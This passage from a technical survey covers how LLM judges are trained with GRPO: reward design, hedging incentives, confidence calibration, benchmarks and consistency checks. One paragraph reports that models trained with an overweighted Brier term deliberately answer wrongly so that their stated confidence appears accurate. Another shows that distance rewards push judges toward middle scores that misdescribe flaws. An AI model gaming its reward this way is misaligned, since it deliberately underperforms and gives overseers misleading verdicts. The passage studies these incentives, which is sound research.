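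Under exact match, the expected reward for an answer is simply the probability that it is right. Under absolute distance, raising the answer helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering it helps as long as more than half lies below, so the best answer is the median. For squared error, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(\hat{s} - s)^2\big] = (\hat{s} - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(s)$$

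where $\mu$ is the mean of the possible reference scores. The judge cannot change the variance, so it does best by answering as close to the mean as the scale allows.

Suppose a proof has one doubtful step. The proof deserves 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it is not, but there is a small chance that experts would treat the step as a minor omission and give 0.5. The probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. For comparison, the last column uses a squared-error reward of $1 - (\hat{s} - s)^2$ on the same scale.

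| Judge's answer | Exact match | Absolute distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

An answer of 0.5 can be wrong nine times in ten and still have the highest expected reward under both distance rewards. Under absolute distance, 0.5 has the highest expected reward whenever neither 0 nor 1 is more than 50% likely to be the correct score. Squared error encourages hedging in even more cases. If a proof deserves 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, then 0.5 is certainly wrong, but its expected reward under squared error is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for an answer of 0. Under absolute distance, the expected rewards are 0.50 for 0.5 and 0.70 for 0, so the judge does better by answering 0.

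Whether hedging is harmful depends on how developers use the score. As an estimate of average quality, 0.5 is reasonable for a proof that is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1. On Shao and colleagues' scale, however, 0.5 means that the overall logic is sound and the errors are minor. A rationale for this score would have to describe the doubtful step as a small flaw, which it almost certainly is not. Exact match avoids this problem but makes the judge choose between 0 and 1 almost at random.

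A compromise is to give less credit for a miss by one level. If such a miss earns $c$ and a miss by two levels earns 0, the hedge in the table has an expected reward of $0.10 + 0.90c$, and an answer of 0 has $0.45 + 0.10c$. Hedging therefore has the higher expected reward only if $c$ is above about 0.44. Shao and colleagues' formula sets $c$ at 0.5. With $c = 0.4$, the judge would get a higher expected reward by answering 0 or 1 than by hedging, and a miss by one level would still earn partial credit.

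None of these rewards encourages a judge to vary its answers in proportion to its uncertainty. If a verdict of "correct" is right with probability 0.6, a judge that always gives it receives an average reward of 0.60 under exact match. A judge that answers "correct" in 60% of its rollouts and "incorrect" in the rest averages $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Training therefore pushes the judge to give the same verdict every time, and the spread of its rollouts becomes a poorer guide to how uncertain the case is.

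### Penalties for wrong verdicts and format rewards

Whitehouse and colleagues tested two changes to the exact-match reward of their 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge: a negative reward for wrong verdicts and a reward for enclosing the reasoning in the prescribed tags. The table gives accuracy in percent on six tests.

| Reward | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
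|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| With a penalty for wrong verdicts | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| With a format reward | 60.2 | 58.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that both additions slightly reduce performance, and they kept the simplest reward. The evidence for a real effect is weak because the tests are small. The penalty lowered the score on FollowBenchEval by 6.3 points, or about 13 of its 205 pairs, and raised it on JudgeBench by 2.9 points, or about 10 of its 350 pairs.

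There is also a mathematical reason to expect little effect from penalizing wrong verdicts. Changing the rewards for correct and wrong verdicts from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 doubles every reward and subtracts 1. Standard GRPO cancels both changes, so the advantages stay the same. The penalty can matter only if training leaves out the division by the standard deviation, or if there is a third outcome, such as an output with no readable verdict. If that third outcome earned 0, a judge on a long scale could gain by giving no readable score whenever its best guess was less than 50% likely to be right.

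Under exact match, a separate format reward is often unnecessary, because an output without a readable verdict cannot match the reference and earns 0 anyway. Developers need a format rule in three situations:

- The formula requires a number. A distance from a missing score is undefined, so the developers have to choose a reward for that case, and it should be no higher than the reward for the worst valid answer.
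- They want something that the score does not depend on. Shao and colleagues require a summary of the faults as well as a score, and check for fixed phrases that introduce each. They multiply the distance reward by 1 if the format is right and by 0 if it is not, so a malformed analysis earns nothing even if its score is perfect.
- The starting model often fails to finish its output properly. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues' judges produced malformed outputs 5–10% of the time, for example by repeating themselves or never stopping. Reinforcement learning brought this below 1%, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement from that stage to better formatting.

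The size of the format penalty probably contributed to that last result. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four match the reference score, three miss by one point and one is malformed. Their rewards are 1, 0.988 and −1, respectively. The malformed rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the exact ones get +0.39 and the near misses +0.37. The update mostly trains the judge to format its output correctly, with almost no training on which score is right. If 5–10% of outputs are malformed and the errors are independent, 34–57% of groups contain at least one. Once malformed outputs are rare, the advantages for exact answers and near misses are clearly different again.

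### Why agreement does not produce honest confidence

A verdict is more useful if it comes with a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. People could then review the doubtful cases, and a training program could give them less weight. A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: among all the verdicts to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. In symbols, if $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one,

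$$E[a \mid q = v] = v \quad \text{for every } v$$

A binary agreement reward does not depend on the judge's stated confidence. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whether the judge states a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99, so the stated confidence can drift during training.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) measured such drift in a model trained to answer questions, whose answers correspond to a judge's verdicts. It used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. If half of the answers have a confidence of 0.9 but are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.10. After training with a binary reward on one set of questions, the model's average calibration error on six other sets was 0.46,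 up from 0.40 before training.

The probabilities that a language model assigns to its own output tokens take no extra computation to obtain, but they are usually a poor measure of a judge's confidence in its verdict. A judge usually settles on a verdict in its rationale, so by the time it writes the verdict down, there is little doubt about the next token. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that these probabilities exceed 0.999 when judges write their verdicts in a structured format. In three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities were higher on average for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

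### Adding a proper scoring rule

Developers can make honesty pay by including the stated confidence in the reward. They need a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A standard choice is the Brier score, $(q - a)^2$. If the verdict is right with probability $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

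The last term does not depend on $q$, so the judge minimises its average penalty by stating $q = p$. If $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating $q = 0.7$ and 0.30 for stating $q = 1$.

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the binary reward:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

If the model's stated confidence equals its chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability honestly. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several texts, this reward cut the calibration error to 0.03, from 0.37 under binary training. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under binary training. On the six other datasets the calibration error was 0.21, lower than under binary training but still large. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from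 the correctness reward, and uses confidence stated both during the reasoning and with the answer.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can gain from deliberately wrong answers if the weight of the Brier term is above 1. Take a judge on a ten-point scale whose best guess is right with probability 0.3. With a weight of 2, giving that guess with a confidence of 0.3 has an expected reward of $0.3 - 2 \times 0.21 = -0.12$. A score that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns exactly 0, so the judge does better by answering wrongly. With a weight of 1, the best guess has an expected reward of 0.09 and is the better choice. A logarithmic penalty can reward deliberately wrong answers at any weight, because it has no upper limit. Tan and colleagues also observed this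 behaviour in training on ordinary datasets, where models answered some questions wrongly so that their stated confidence would be accurate.

A judge with only two verdicts has no such option. Reversing a verdict that is right with probability 0.7 gives one that is right with probability 0.3, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for both. The reward for correctness therefore favours the original verdict.

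A pairwise judge can also give only a probability, with no separate verdict. In *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge states a probability $p$ that response B is better and receives a reward of $1 - (p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the label prefers B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of annotators would prefer B, the expected reward is highest at $p = 0.7$, even though each training pair has a single label. An exact-match reward would train the judge to answer B, which would not show that 30% of annotators disagree.

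Li and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in this way on 50,000 pairs. Agreement with the majority preference rose to 87.1%, from 78.9% for the same model prompted to reason first. The mean squared error against the actual split of preferences fell from 0.107 to 0.076. But the expected calibration error barely changed, from 0.087 to 0.088, so most of the gain came from telling the pairs apart better. With a Qwen model, the calibration error fell from 0.169 to 0.102. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, and real people may disagree in other ways.

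Stated confidence is also coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that models use only a handful of numbers, even after training with a Brier term, so right and wrong answers often share the same value. Its method reserves two tokens for "high" and "low" confidence and calculates the confidence from their relative probability. The program reads this number directly instead of sampling it as text, so ordinary gradient descent can train it. Unlike the probability of the verdict token, this number is trained specifically to reflect correctness. In mathematics and programming, the method gave better accuracy and calibration than the methods the paper compared it with.

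### Calibrating the scores after training

Developers can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this with a model of about 26 billion parameters that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and returns the probability that its final answer is correct. It writes no rationale, so it is not a generative judge, but the correction could apply to any judge that gives a probability. It has two steps:

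1. Ask the question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and average the two probabilities of "correct".
2. Adjust the average $p$ with a two-parameter formula, known as Platt scaling: $r = \sigma\big(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\big)$.

The researchers fitted $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$ to 1,024 labelled solutions by other models. With these values, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71. They then froze both numbers and used $r$ to reward a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B.

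On the 25,600 solutions that the policy wrote during training, the expected calibration error was 0.074 and the Brier score was 0.077. A judge built on the same base model, with the same two corrections but with its probabilities read from the next token, had a calibration error of 0.141 and a Brier score of 0.106. The Brier score is the stronger evidence, because a model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell good solutions from bad ones. For example, if 60% of solutions are correct, a model that answers 0.6 every time has a calibration error of 0.

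The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the reference answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. The evidence that calibration caused the gain is weaker, because the policy trained with the worse-calibrated judge reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference is within the noise of a single run. GRPO learns from differences in reward between solutions to the same problem, so a judge that overrates them all by the same amount does little damage.

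Calibration can also fail on new material. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems it usually failed, its solutions received an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. In programming, solutions with an uncorrected probability above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled programs lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The reinforcement learning results cover only mathematics, with one small policy and one run per reward.

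### Which reward to use

For two-way verdicts, exact match is enough, and it gives the same rewards as the distance formulas. If people or programs will act on the judge's confidence, it is sensible to add a Brier term with a weight of 1. If developers have only preference pairs but need scores for single responses, they can have the judge score each response separately and reward it when the preferred one scores higher, as long as they don't treat those scores as absolute grades.

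Partial credit suits ordered scales on which middle scores are common, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5 or quality from 0 to 9. The choice between absolute and squared error depends on whether the median or the mean is more useful. Suppose a response deserves 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, because it may contain a disqualifying mistake. Absolute error favours the median, 8, while squared error favours 6, the whole number nearest the mean of 6.4. The 6 reflects the risk, which may help when many scores are averaged, but it matches neither score this response could deserve.

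Rewarding only exact matches is usually safer when a scale's middle values are rarely right. This would apply to Shao and colleagues' proof scale if experts seldom gave 0.5. Developers can check for hedging by comparing how often the judge and the experts give the middle score on proofs kept out of training. If the judge gives it much more often, developers can reduce the credit for near misses or split the scale into two yes-or-no questions, first whether the proof has a fatal error and then whether it has a minor one.

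## Running the training and measuring agreement

To train a judge with GRPO, developers choose a base model, write a judging prompt, and decide whether the judge should first imitate written examples. They then run the reinforcement learning, choose which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to keep, and measure how often the judge agrees with reference verdicts it has not trained on.

### The base model and the prompt

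A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how well its base model can do the task it judges. Sun and colleagues had twelve models solve questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and judge pairs of answers to such questions. Qwen2.5-7B solved 50.3% of the questions and judged 60.0% of the pairs correctly. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 64.5% and judged 66.7% correctly, and a reasoning model of the same size solved 81.5% and judged 79.4% correctly.

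Training doesn't always make up for a smaller base model. Whitehouse and colleagues tested their J1 judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is right and the other wrong. Their trained 8-billion-parameter judge scored 59.2%, while a 70-billion-parameter model with no judge training scored 65.7%. On RewardBench, which is easier, the trained small judge and the untrained large one both scored about 85%.

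The judging prompt specifies the criteria and output format. J1 prompts the model to state its criteria, compare the responses in detail, and write its own reference answer when that would help. The prompt also instructs the model to ignore the order and length of the responses and to finish with A or B inside fixed tags.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the judge write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. Accuracy on PPE Correctness was 58.9%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt. Asking for two scores instead of a verdict gave 59.7%, and asking for the scores and a verdict gave 59.3%. The choice of prompt therefore seems to matter little if the judge is trained with it. Scores have a practical advantage because they can show how strongly the judge prefers a response and can rank more than two responses.

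### Whether to begin with imitation

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model shows in some of its rollouts. If a base model rarely compares responses carefully, developers can first fine-tune it on assessments written by a stronger model.

This first stage can use little data. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used only 707 examples. The researchers started with 10,000 preference pairs, had judge models assess each pair three times, and kept the 1,496 pairs with at least one wrong verdict. Removing pairs with similar instructions left 870, and an accuracy check left 707. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for these pairs, and the researchers shortened it before training.

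The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B's RewardBench accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| Imitation only | 76.5% |
| GRPO only | 80.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 84.1% |

GRPO worked without the first stage, imitation, but including it added another 3.3 points. The quality of the examples also mattered. Results were much worse when DeepSeek-V3, which is not a dedicated reasoning model, wrote the reasoning in them. Imitation on 1,000 random pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, gave no improvement.

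Some developers use far more examples. Chen, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned STEP-GRM on 20,000 written evaluations before using 5,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning first is less useful when the base model already reasons at length and reliably follows the output format.

### Running GRPO

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a language model of that name, describes a large training run for a judge. NVIDIA started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, and applied GRPO directly. Each prompt contained a conversation and two candidate responses. At each step, the judge wrote 8 assessments for each of 128 prompts, and NVIDIA updated it once on all 1,024 assessments.

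The reward fell by one point for each point of difference between the model's helpfulness and ranking scores and the reference scores, and by another 10 for a format error. Accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal validation set rose steadily during training.

Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter judge for 300 steps, with a batch size of 128 and 16 rollouts per prompt. That comes to 38,400 prompts and over 600,000 rollouts, or about two passes through their 20,000 examples. Whitehouse and colleagues used only 5 rollouts per prompt. Both teams set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to $10^{-6}$, though Whitehouse and colleagues lowered it late in the 70-billion-parameter run. That run used 64 A100 processors, compared with 8 for the small judge.

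Other settings made less difference or did harm:

- **Penalty for drifting from the starting model.** For the small J1 judge, removing it lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.4% to 69.8%, but changed results on five other tests by less than a point. The researchers removed it for the large judge to allow more exploration.
- **Bonus for more varied output.** This lowered J1's accuracy on all six tests and made its rationales longer and more repetitive.
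- **Bonus for longer reasoning.** Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, tried a small bonus for reasoning of more than 120 tokens. Their judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.1 to 71.3.
- **Choice of algorithm.** Huang and colleagues' Llama judge reached 84.1% on RewardBench with GRPO, but only 73.2% with Proximal Policy Optimization.

J1 gained nothing from a format reward, but when Huang and colleagues removed theirs, their 32-billion-parameter judge fell from 90.5% to 79.4% on RewardBench. The two projects used different base models and output formats, so it's sensible to measure how often a new judge produces malformed output before leaving out the format reward.

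### Groups that teach nothing

When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal about the verdict. Any penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies, so the update can pull the judge back towards that model.

Average reward is a poor way to detect this problem. Suppose the average is 0.75. If the judge has a 75% chance of success on every prompt, only about 10% of groups of eight will have identical rewards. If it always succeeds on three-quarters of the prompts and always fails on the rest, every group will have identical rewards. Developers therefore need to record the share of groups with identical rewards at each step, and count the all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

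If many groups have every verdict marked correct, the data has become too easy. If many have every verdict marked wrong, the task may be too hard, the labels may be wrong, or the program may be failing to parse the verdicts. Reading a few of the all-wrong groups will usually show which.

Larger groups are less likely to have identical rewards. For a prompt on which the judge is right 90% of the time, the chance is 59% with 5 rollouts, 43% with 8 and 19% with 16. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report by Shopee's language model team, describes using larger groups to train a policy. The team removed prompts that smaller models almost always solved, then increased the number of rollouts, which reduced the share of groups with identical rewards by 17%. After further changes to the reward, about 5% of groups still had identical rewards.

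Another option is to discard such groups and sample new prompts, but this wastes the rollouts already generated. Filtering by difficulty in advance takes less compute, though the filter becomes outdated as the judge improves. When NVIDIA trained its policy, it measured success rates again once progress levelled off, then selected new data.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The last checkpoint is not always the best, so developers compare several on labelled examples kept out of training. The chosen checkpoint's score on those examples tends to overstate its accuracy, because the choice favours checkpoints that happened to do well on them. Whitehouse and colleagues chose J1's checkpoints by their accuracy on RewardBench, so its RewardBench scores are probably slightly too high. Its scores on the other benchmarks don't have this problem. A judge's agreement with the labels is only a weak guide to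 how well it will train a policy.

### Six recipes compared

The table compares six judges trained by reinforcement learning. The details of RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM come from Sun et al. and Whitehouse et al., who used these judges for comparison.

| Judge | Starting model | Data for reinforcement learning | First stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama, 8B and 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | None | Correct verdict |
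| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | 100,000 pairs with GPT-4 scores | None | Order and closeness of scores, size of the gap, format |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5, or Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | About 73,000 pairs in total for the 7B Qwen2.5 version | Imitation of stronger models for the Qwen2.5 version | Correct verdict |
| DeepSeek-GRM | A 27B model | 237,000 examples | 1.27 million judging examples | Agreement with the reference |
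| Think-J | Llama-3 8B; Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | About 9,800 pairs for the 32B version | 707 examples | Correct verdict, format, strength of preference |
| S2J | Qwen2.5 7B | 20,000 pairs | None | Correct verdict and correct solution |

JudgeLRM has the most elaborate reward. A correctly formatted output earns 1 point. The judge gains 2 points for putting the two responses in the right order and loses 1.5 for getting the order wrong. It gets another point for matching both reference scores exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and its scores are off by at most 2 in total. It gets a final 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the gap between the reference scores.

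Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 5. A judge that gives 8 and 5 earns 4.2 points, one that gives 9 and 5 earns 3.8, and one that gives 5 and 8 earns −0.5. A judge that gives 10 and 1 still earns 3.2, so the order of the scores matters much more than their accuracy. The smaller terms, for closeness and the size of the gap, still seem to help. When Chen, Hu and colleagues removed them, agreement with human labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8%.

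More data did not reliably produce a better judge. Sun and colleagues compared judges built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, averaging their accuracy over four benchmarks. S2J scored 72.7% after training on 20,000 pairs, and the Qwen2.5 version of RM-R1 scored 71.3% after training on 72,700. On PPE Correctness, the small J1 judge scored 59.2% and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, though J1 used less than a tenth of the data and had under a third of the parameters. DeepSeek-GRM was better at predicting people's preferences, scoring 64.7% to J1's 60.3%.

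### Solving a problem and judging answers to it

A model can solve a problem correctly and still choose the wrong answer when it acts as a judge. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$.

Substituting the given point gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$. The new point is (8, 2), and the answer is the sum of its coordinates, 10. Qwen2.5-7B got this answer when asked to solve the problem. When asked to judge two answers, it approved one that halved the 4 to get the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. It then criticised the correct answer, wrongly stating that (8, 2) did not follow from the equation.

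Sun and colleagues measure this gap as the share of solved problems on which the judge still gives the wrong verdict:

$$P(\text{wrong verdict} \mid \text{correct solution})$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over three sets of questions was 37.3%. To reduce this average, S2J prompts the judge to write its own solution before it assesses the two responses. A correct verdict and a correct solution each earn 0.5.

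Creative writing and similar tasks have no reference answer, so a separate scalar reward model scores the judge's own response and the two responses it is judging. The judge earns the second 0.5 if its response scores above the midpoint between the other two scores. If the scalar model ranks the two judged responses incorrectly, the program ignores its scores and rewards only the verdict.

Sun and colleagues also trained judges with only one half of the reward.

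| Reward | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Wrong verdicts on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Solution only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

Training the judge only to solve problems made its verdicts worse. The combined reward worked best, probably because the judge more often had a correct solution to compare the responses with, and still received a higher reward for a correct verdict.

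The measure probably overstates the gap on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32% of them correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Many of its "solved" questions may therefore have been lucky guesses, which would not help it judge other answers. On these questions it gave the wrong verdict 44.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain the results on MATH, where the gap fell from 33.7% to 12.1%, because its problems are not multiple choice.

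### What reinforcement learning adds

The largest reported gain comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used several methods to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose the better of two stories.

| Method | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| No training | 60.0% |
| Self-taught reasoning | 60.7% |
| Imitation of a larger model's reasoning | 64.7% |
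| GRPO | 83.2% |

Self-taught reasoning, in which a model trains only on its own rationales that led to the right verdict, barely helped. Mahan and colleagues had found the same in an earlier experiment.

These figures measure the judge's agreement with the gold evaluator that produced the labels, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. The gold evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. If the judge's disagreements with the gold evaluator were independent of the gold evaluator's disagreements with the votes, the judge would agree with the votes about 69% of the time ($0.832 \times 0.79 + 0.168 \times 0.21$). The true figure could be higher or lower.

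Some of the gain probably also comes from training on the gold evaluator's labels, whatever the method. Raychev and colleagues found that judges fine-tuned to give a verdict with no rationale also did far better than untrained models, though not as well as the GRPO judges. The 4-billion-parameter judge imitated the reasoning of a larger model, which may have judged outputs differently from the gold evaluator. That would put imitation at a disadvantage.

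Gains are smaller when the alternative is already strong:

- The large J1 judge improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge of the same size trained on the same data with direct preference optimization, reached 70.2%.
- JudgeLRM's 7-billion-parameter model agreed with human labels 64.0% of the time before training, 73.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.3% after reinforcement learning alone.
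- After imitating 20,000 evaluations, STEP-GRM's base model agreed with human preferences 72.8% of the time. GRPO with an outcome-only reward raised this to 74.9%.

The improvement also varies by task. On PPE Preference, which uses people's votes, the large J1 judge improved only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The judge was trained on synthetic pairs that contained no human preferences. Training on problems with known answers can make a judge better at finding mistakes without making it much better at predicting what people like.

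### What the benchmarks contain

Most benchmarks for judges consist of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. The scores in the table are among the highest in the papers compared here.

| Benchmark | Contents | Source of the labels | High reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning | Pairs with a checkable difference, such as a factual error or a bug | 93.8% |
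| RM-Bench | About 4,000 comparisons on chat, mathematics, code and safety, with variations in style | Known correctness, or an error introduced into one response | 88.6% |
| JudgeBench | 350 difficult pairs of GPT-4o responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | Known answers and automatic tests | 81.6% |
| PPE Preference | More than 10,000 pairs from 20 models, in over 121 languages | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 68.3% |
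| PPE Correctness | About 12,700 pairs on knowledge, science, mathematics, code and following instructions | Known answers and automatic tests | 76.5% |

The papers mostly tested older or smaller models, so these scores are not the highest as of late 2026. The JudgeBench score comes from *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which used an 8-billion-parameter judge with voting over 16 samples. The other four come from Whitehouse and colleagues' 2025 comparisons. In a more recent test, the 8-billion-parameter version of STEP-GRM scored 87.2% on RewardBench and 75.7% on RM-Bench.

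RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is a harder successor to RewardBench. It uses new prompts, and on most of them the model being tested must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Its categories include factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics and safety, and its labels come partly from programs and partly from models' judgments. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

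RM-Bench tests whether a judge can ignore style. In its easy comparisons, the better response has the more elaborate style, while in the hard ones the worse response does. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a scalar reward model that scores 89.0% on the easy comparisons and 46.6% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter judge scores 82.9% and 68.5%. An overall average would hide most of this difference.

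Researchers also score the same benchmark in different ways. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge chooses the better response in both presentation orders. A judge guessing independently each time would score 25%. DeepSeek-R1's score of 68.9% on this measure is therefore not comparable with accuracy in a single order.

Chance also affects accuracy more on small benchmarks. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points for the 350 pairs in JudgeBench and 0.4 points for the 12,700 in PPE Correctness. A three-point lead may therefore be due to chance on JudgeBench, but this is unlikely on PPE Correctness.

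### Correcting for chance agreement

Agreement can be high simply because one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge gave each verdict as often as it does now, but independently of the responses.

Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge labels all of them correct. It agrees with the reference on 90 answers, so $p_o = 0.90$. The agreement expected by chance is $1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.90$. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.90)/(1 - 0.90) = 0$, even though the judge agrees with the reference 90% of the time.

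A second judge accepts 85 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones, whereas the first judge rejects none of the wrong ones. The second judge's agreement is 93%, only three points higher than the first's. It labels 87 answers correct in all, so the expected agreement is $0.87 \times 0.9 + 0.13 \times 0.1 = 0.796$, and kappa is $(0.93 - 0.796)/(1 - 0.796)$, or about 0.66.

When the better response comes first in exactly half the pairs, the expected agreement is always 0.5, so kappa is $2p_o - 1$. The large J1 judge's improvement on PPE Correctness, from 65.7% to 72.9%, would mean an increase in kappa from 0.31 to 0.46 on balanced pairs.

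Kappa matters most for pointwise judges and for tests with uneven labels. Chen, Hu and colleagues report F1 for a similar reason. On one of their tests, with verdicts of win, tie or loss, an older judge, PandaLM, agreed with the labels 68.6% of the time but had an F1 score of only 39.4. A difference that large usually means the judge does badly on the rarer verdicts. The clearest reports also give the number of errors of each kind, since accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one can have very different consequences.

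### Voting over several samples

A judge can assess the same pair several times and return the most common verdict. With 32 samples, the small J1 judge improved from 59.2% to 61.9% on PPE Correctness, and the large one from 72.9% to 73.7%. GRAM-R² gained only 0.4 to 0.8 points from 16 samples on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes, which limits how much majority voting helps. For example, a judge that is right 95% of the time on 70% of the pairs and 10% of the time on the others is right 69.5% of the time on average. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts raises this only to about 70%, because voting also makes the judge more consistently wrong on the difficult pairs. If the judge instead had an independent 69.5% chance of being right each time it assessed any pair, the majority would be right about 99% of the time.

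Averaging helps pointwise judges more. The large pointwise J1 judge improved from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness when the researchers averaged 32 scores per response. With only one score per response, 13.7% of pairs were tied, and ties counted as wrong. Breaking those ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 72%, so much of the improvement probably came from having fewer ties.

The compute needed for voting rises in proportion to the number of samples. J1's pairwise rationales were about 500 tokens long, so 32 of them take about 16,000 tokens per pair, and twice that if the judge sees both orders. This may be practical for a final evaluation, but it requires a lot of compute when a policy needs thousands of judgments at every training step. Raychev and colleagues also found modest gains from voting over 5 or 16 samples, but used one sample per order when training policies.

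To save computation on easy cases, Xue and colleagues have their model reason at length only when its short answers disagree. The model first produces several short answers. If at least 80% of them agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model chooses the best one. About 58% of their benchmark samples needed only the short answers. However, the model also skips the longer reasoning when the short answers agree on the same mistake.

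## Making verdicts consistent

A judge is consistent if its verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the responses. If it picks response A when A comes first, and B when B comes first, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Developers can check for this without reference verdicts, so they can test the judge on unlabelled responses.

### Five tests

| What changes | Test | Sign of inconsistency |
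|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses | Judge each pair twice, swapping the two responses | A different response wins |
| Random sampling | Judge the same input several times | The verdicts or scores differ |
| Pointwise or pairwise judging | Score each response alone, then compare the two directly | The winner is not the response with the higher score |
| Chain of comparisons | Judge all three pairs among A, B and C | A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A |
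| Format or length | Change a response's layout, or add padding, without changing its content | The verdict changes |

When the order of two responses is swapped, judges change their verdicts more often on harder tasks. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 judges on three tests of general quality and on the harder JudgeBench. The judges were much less consistent on JudgeBench, and the paper interprets this as a sign of guessing.

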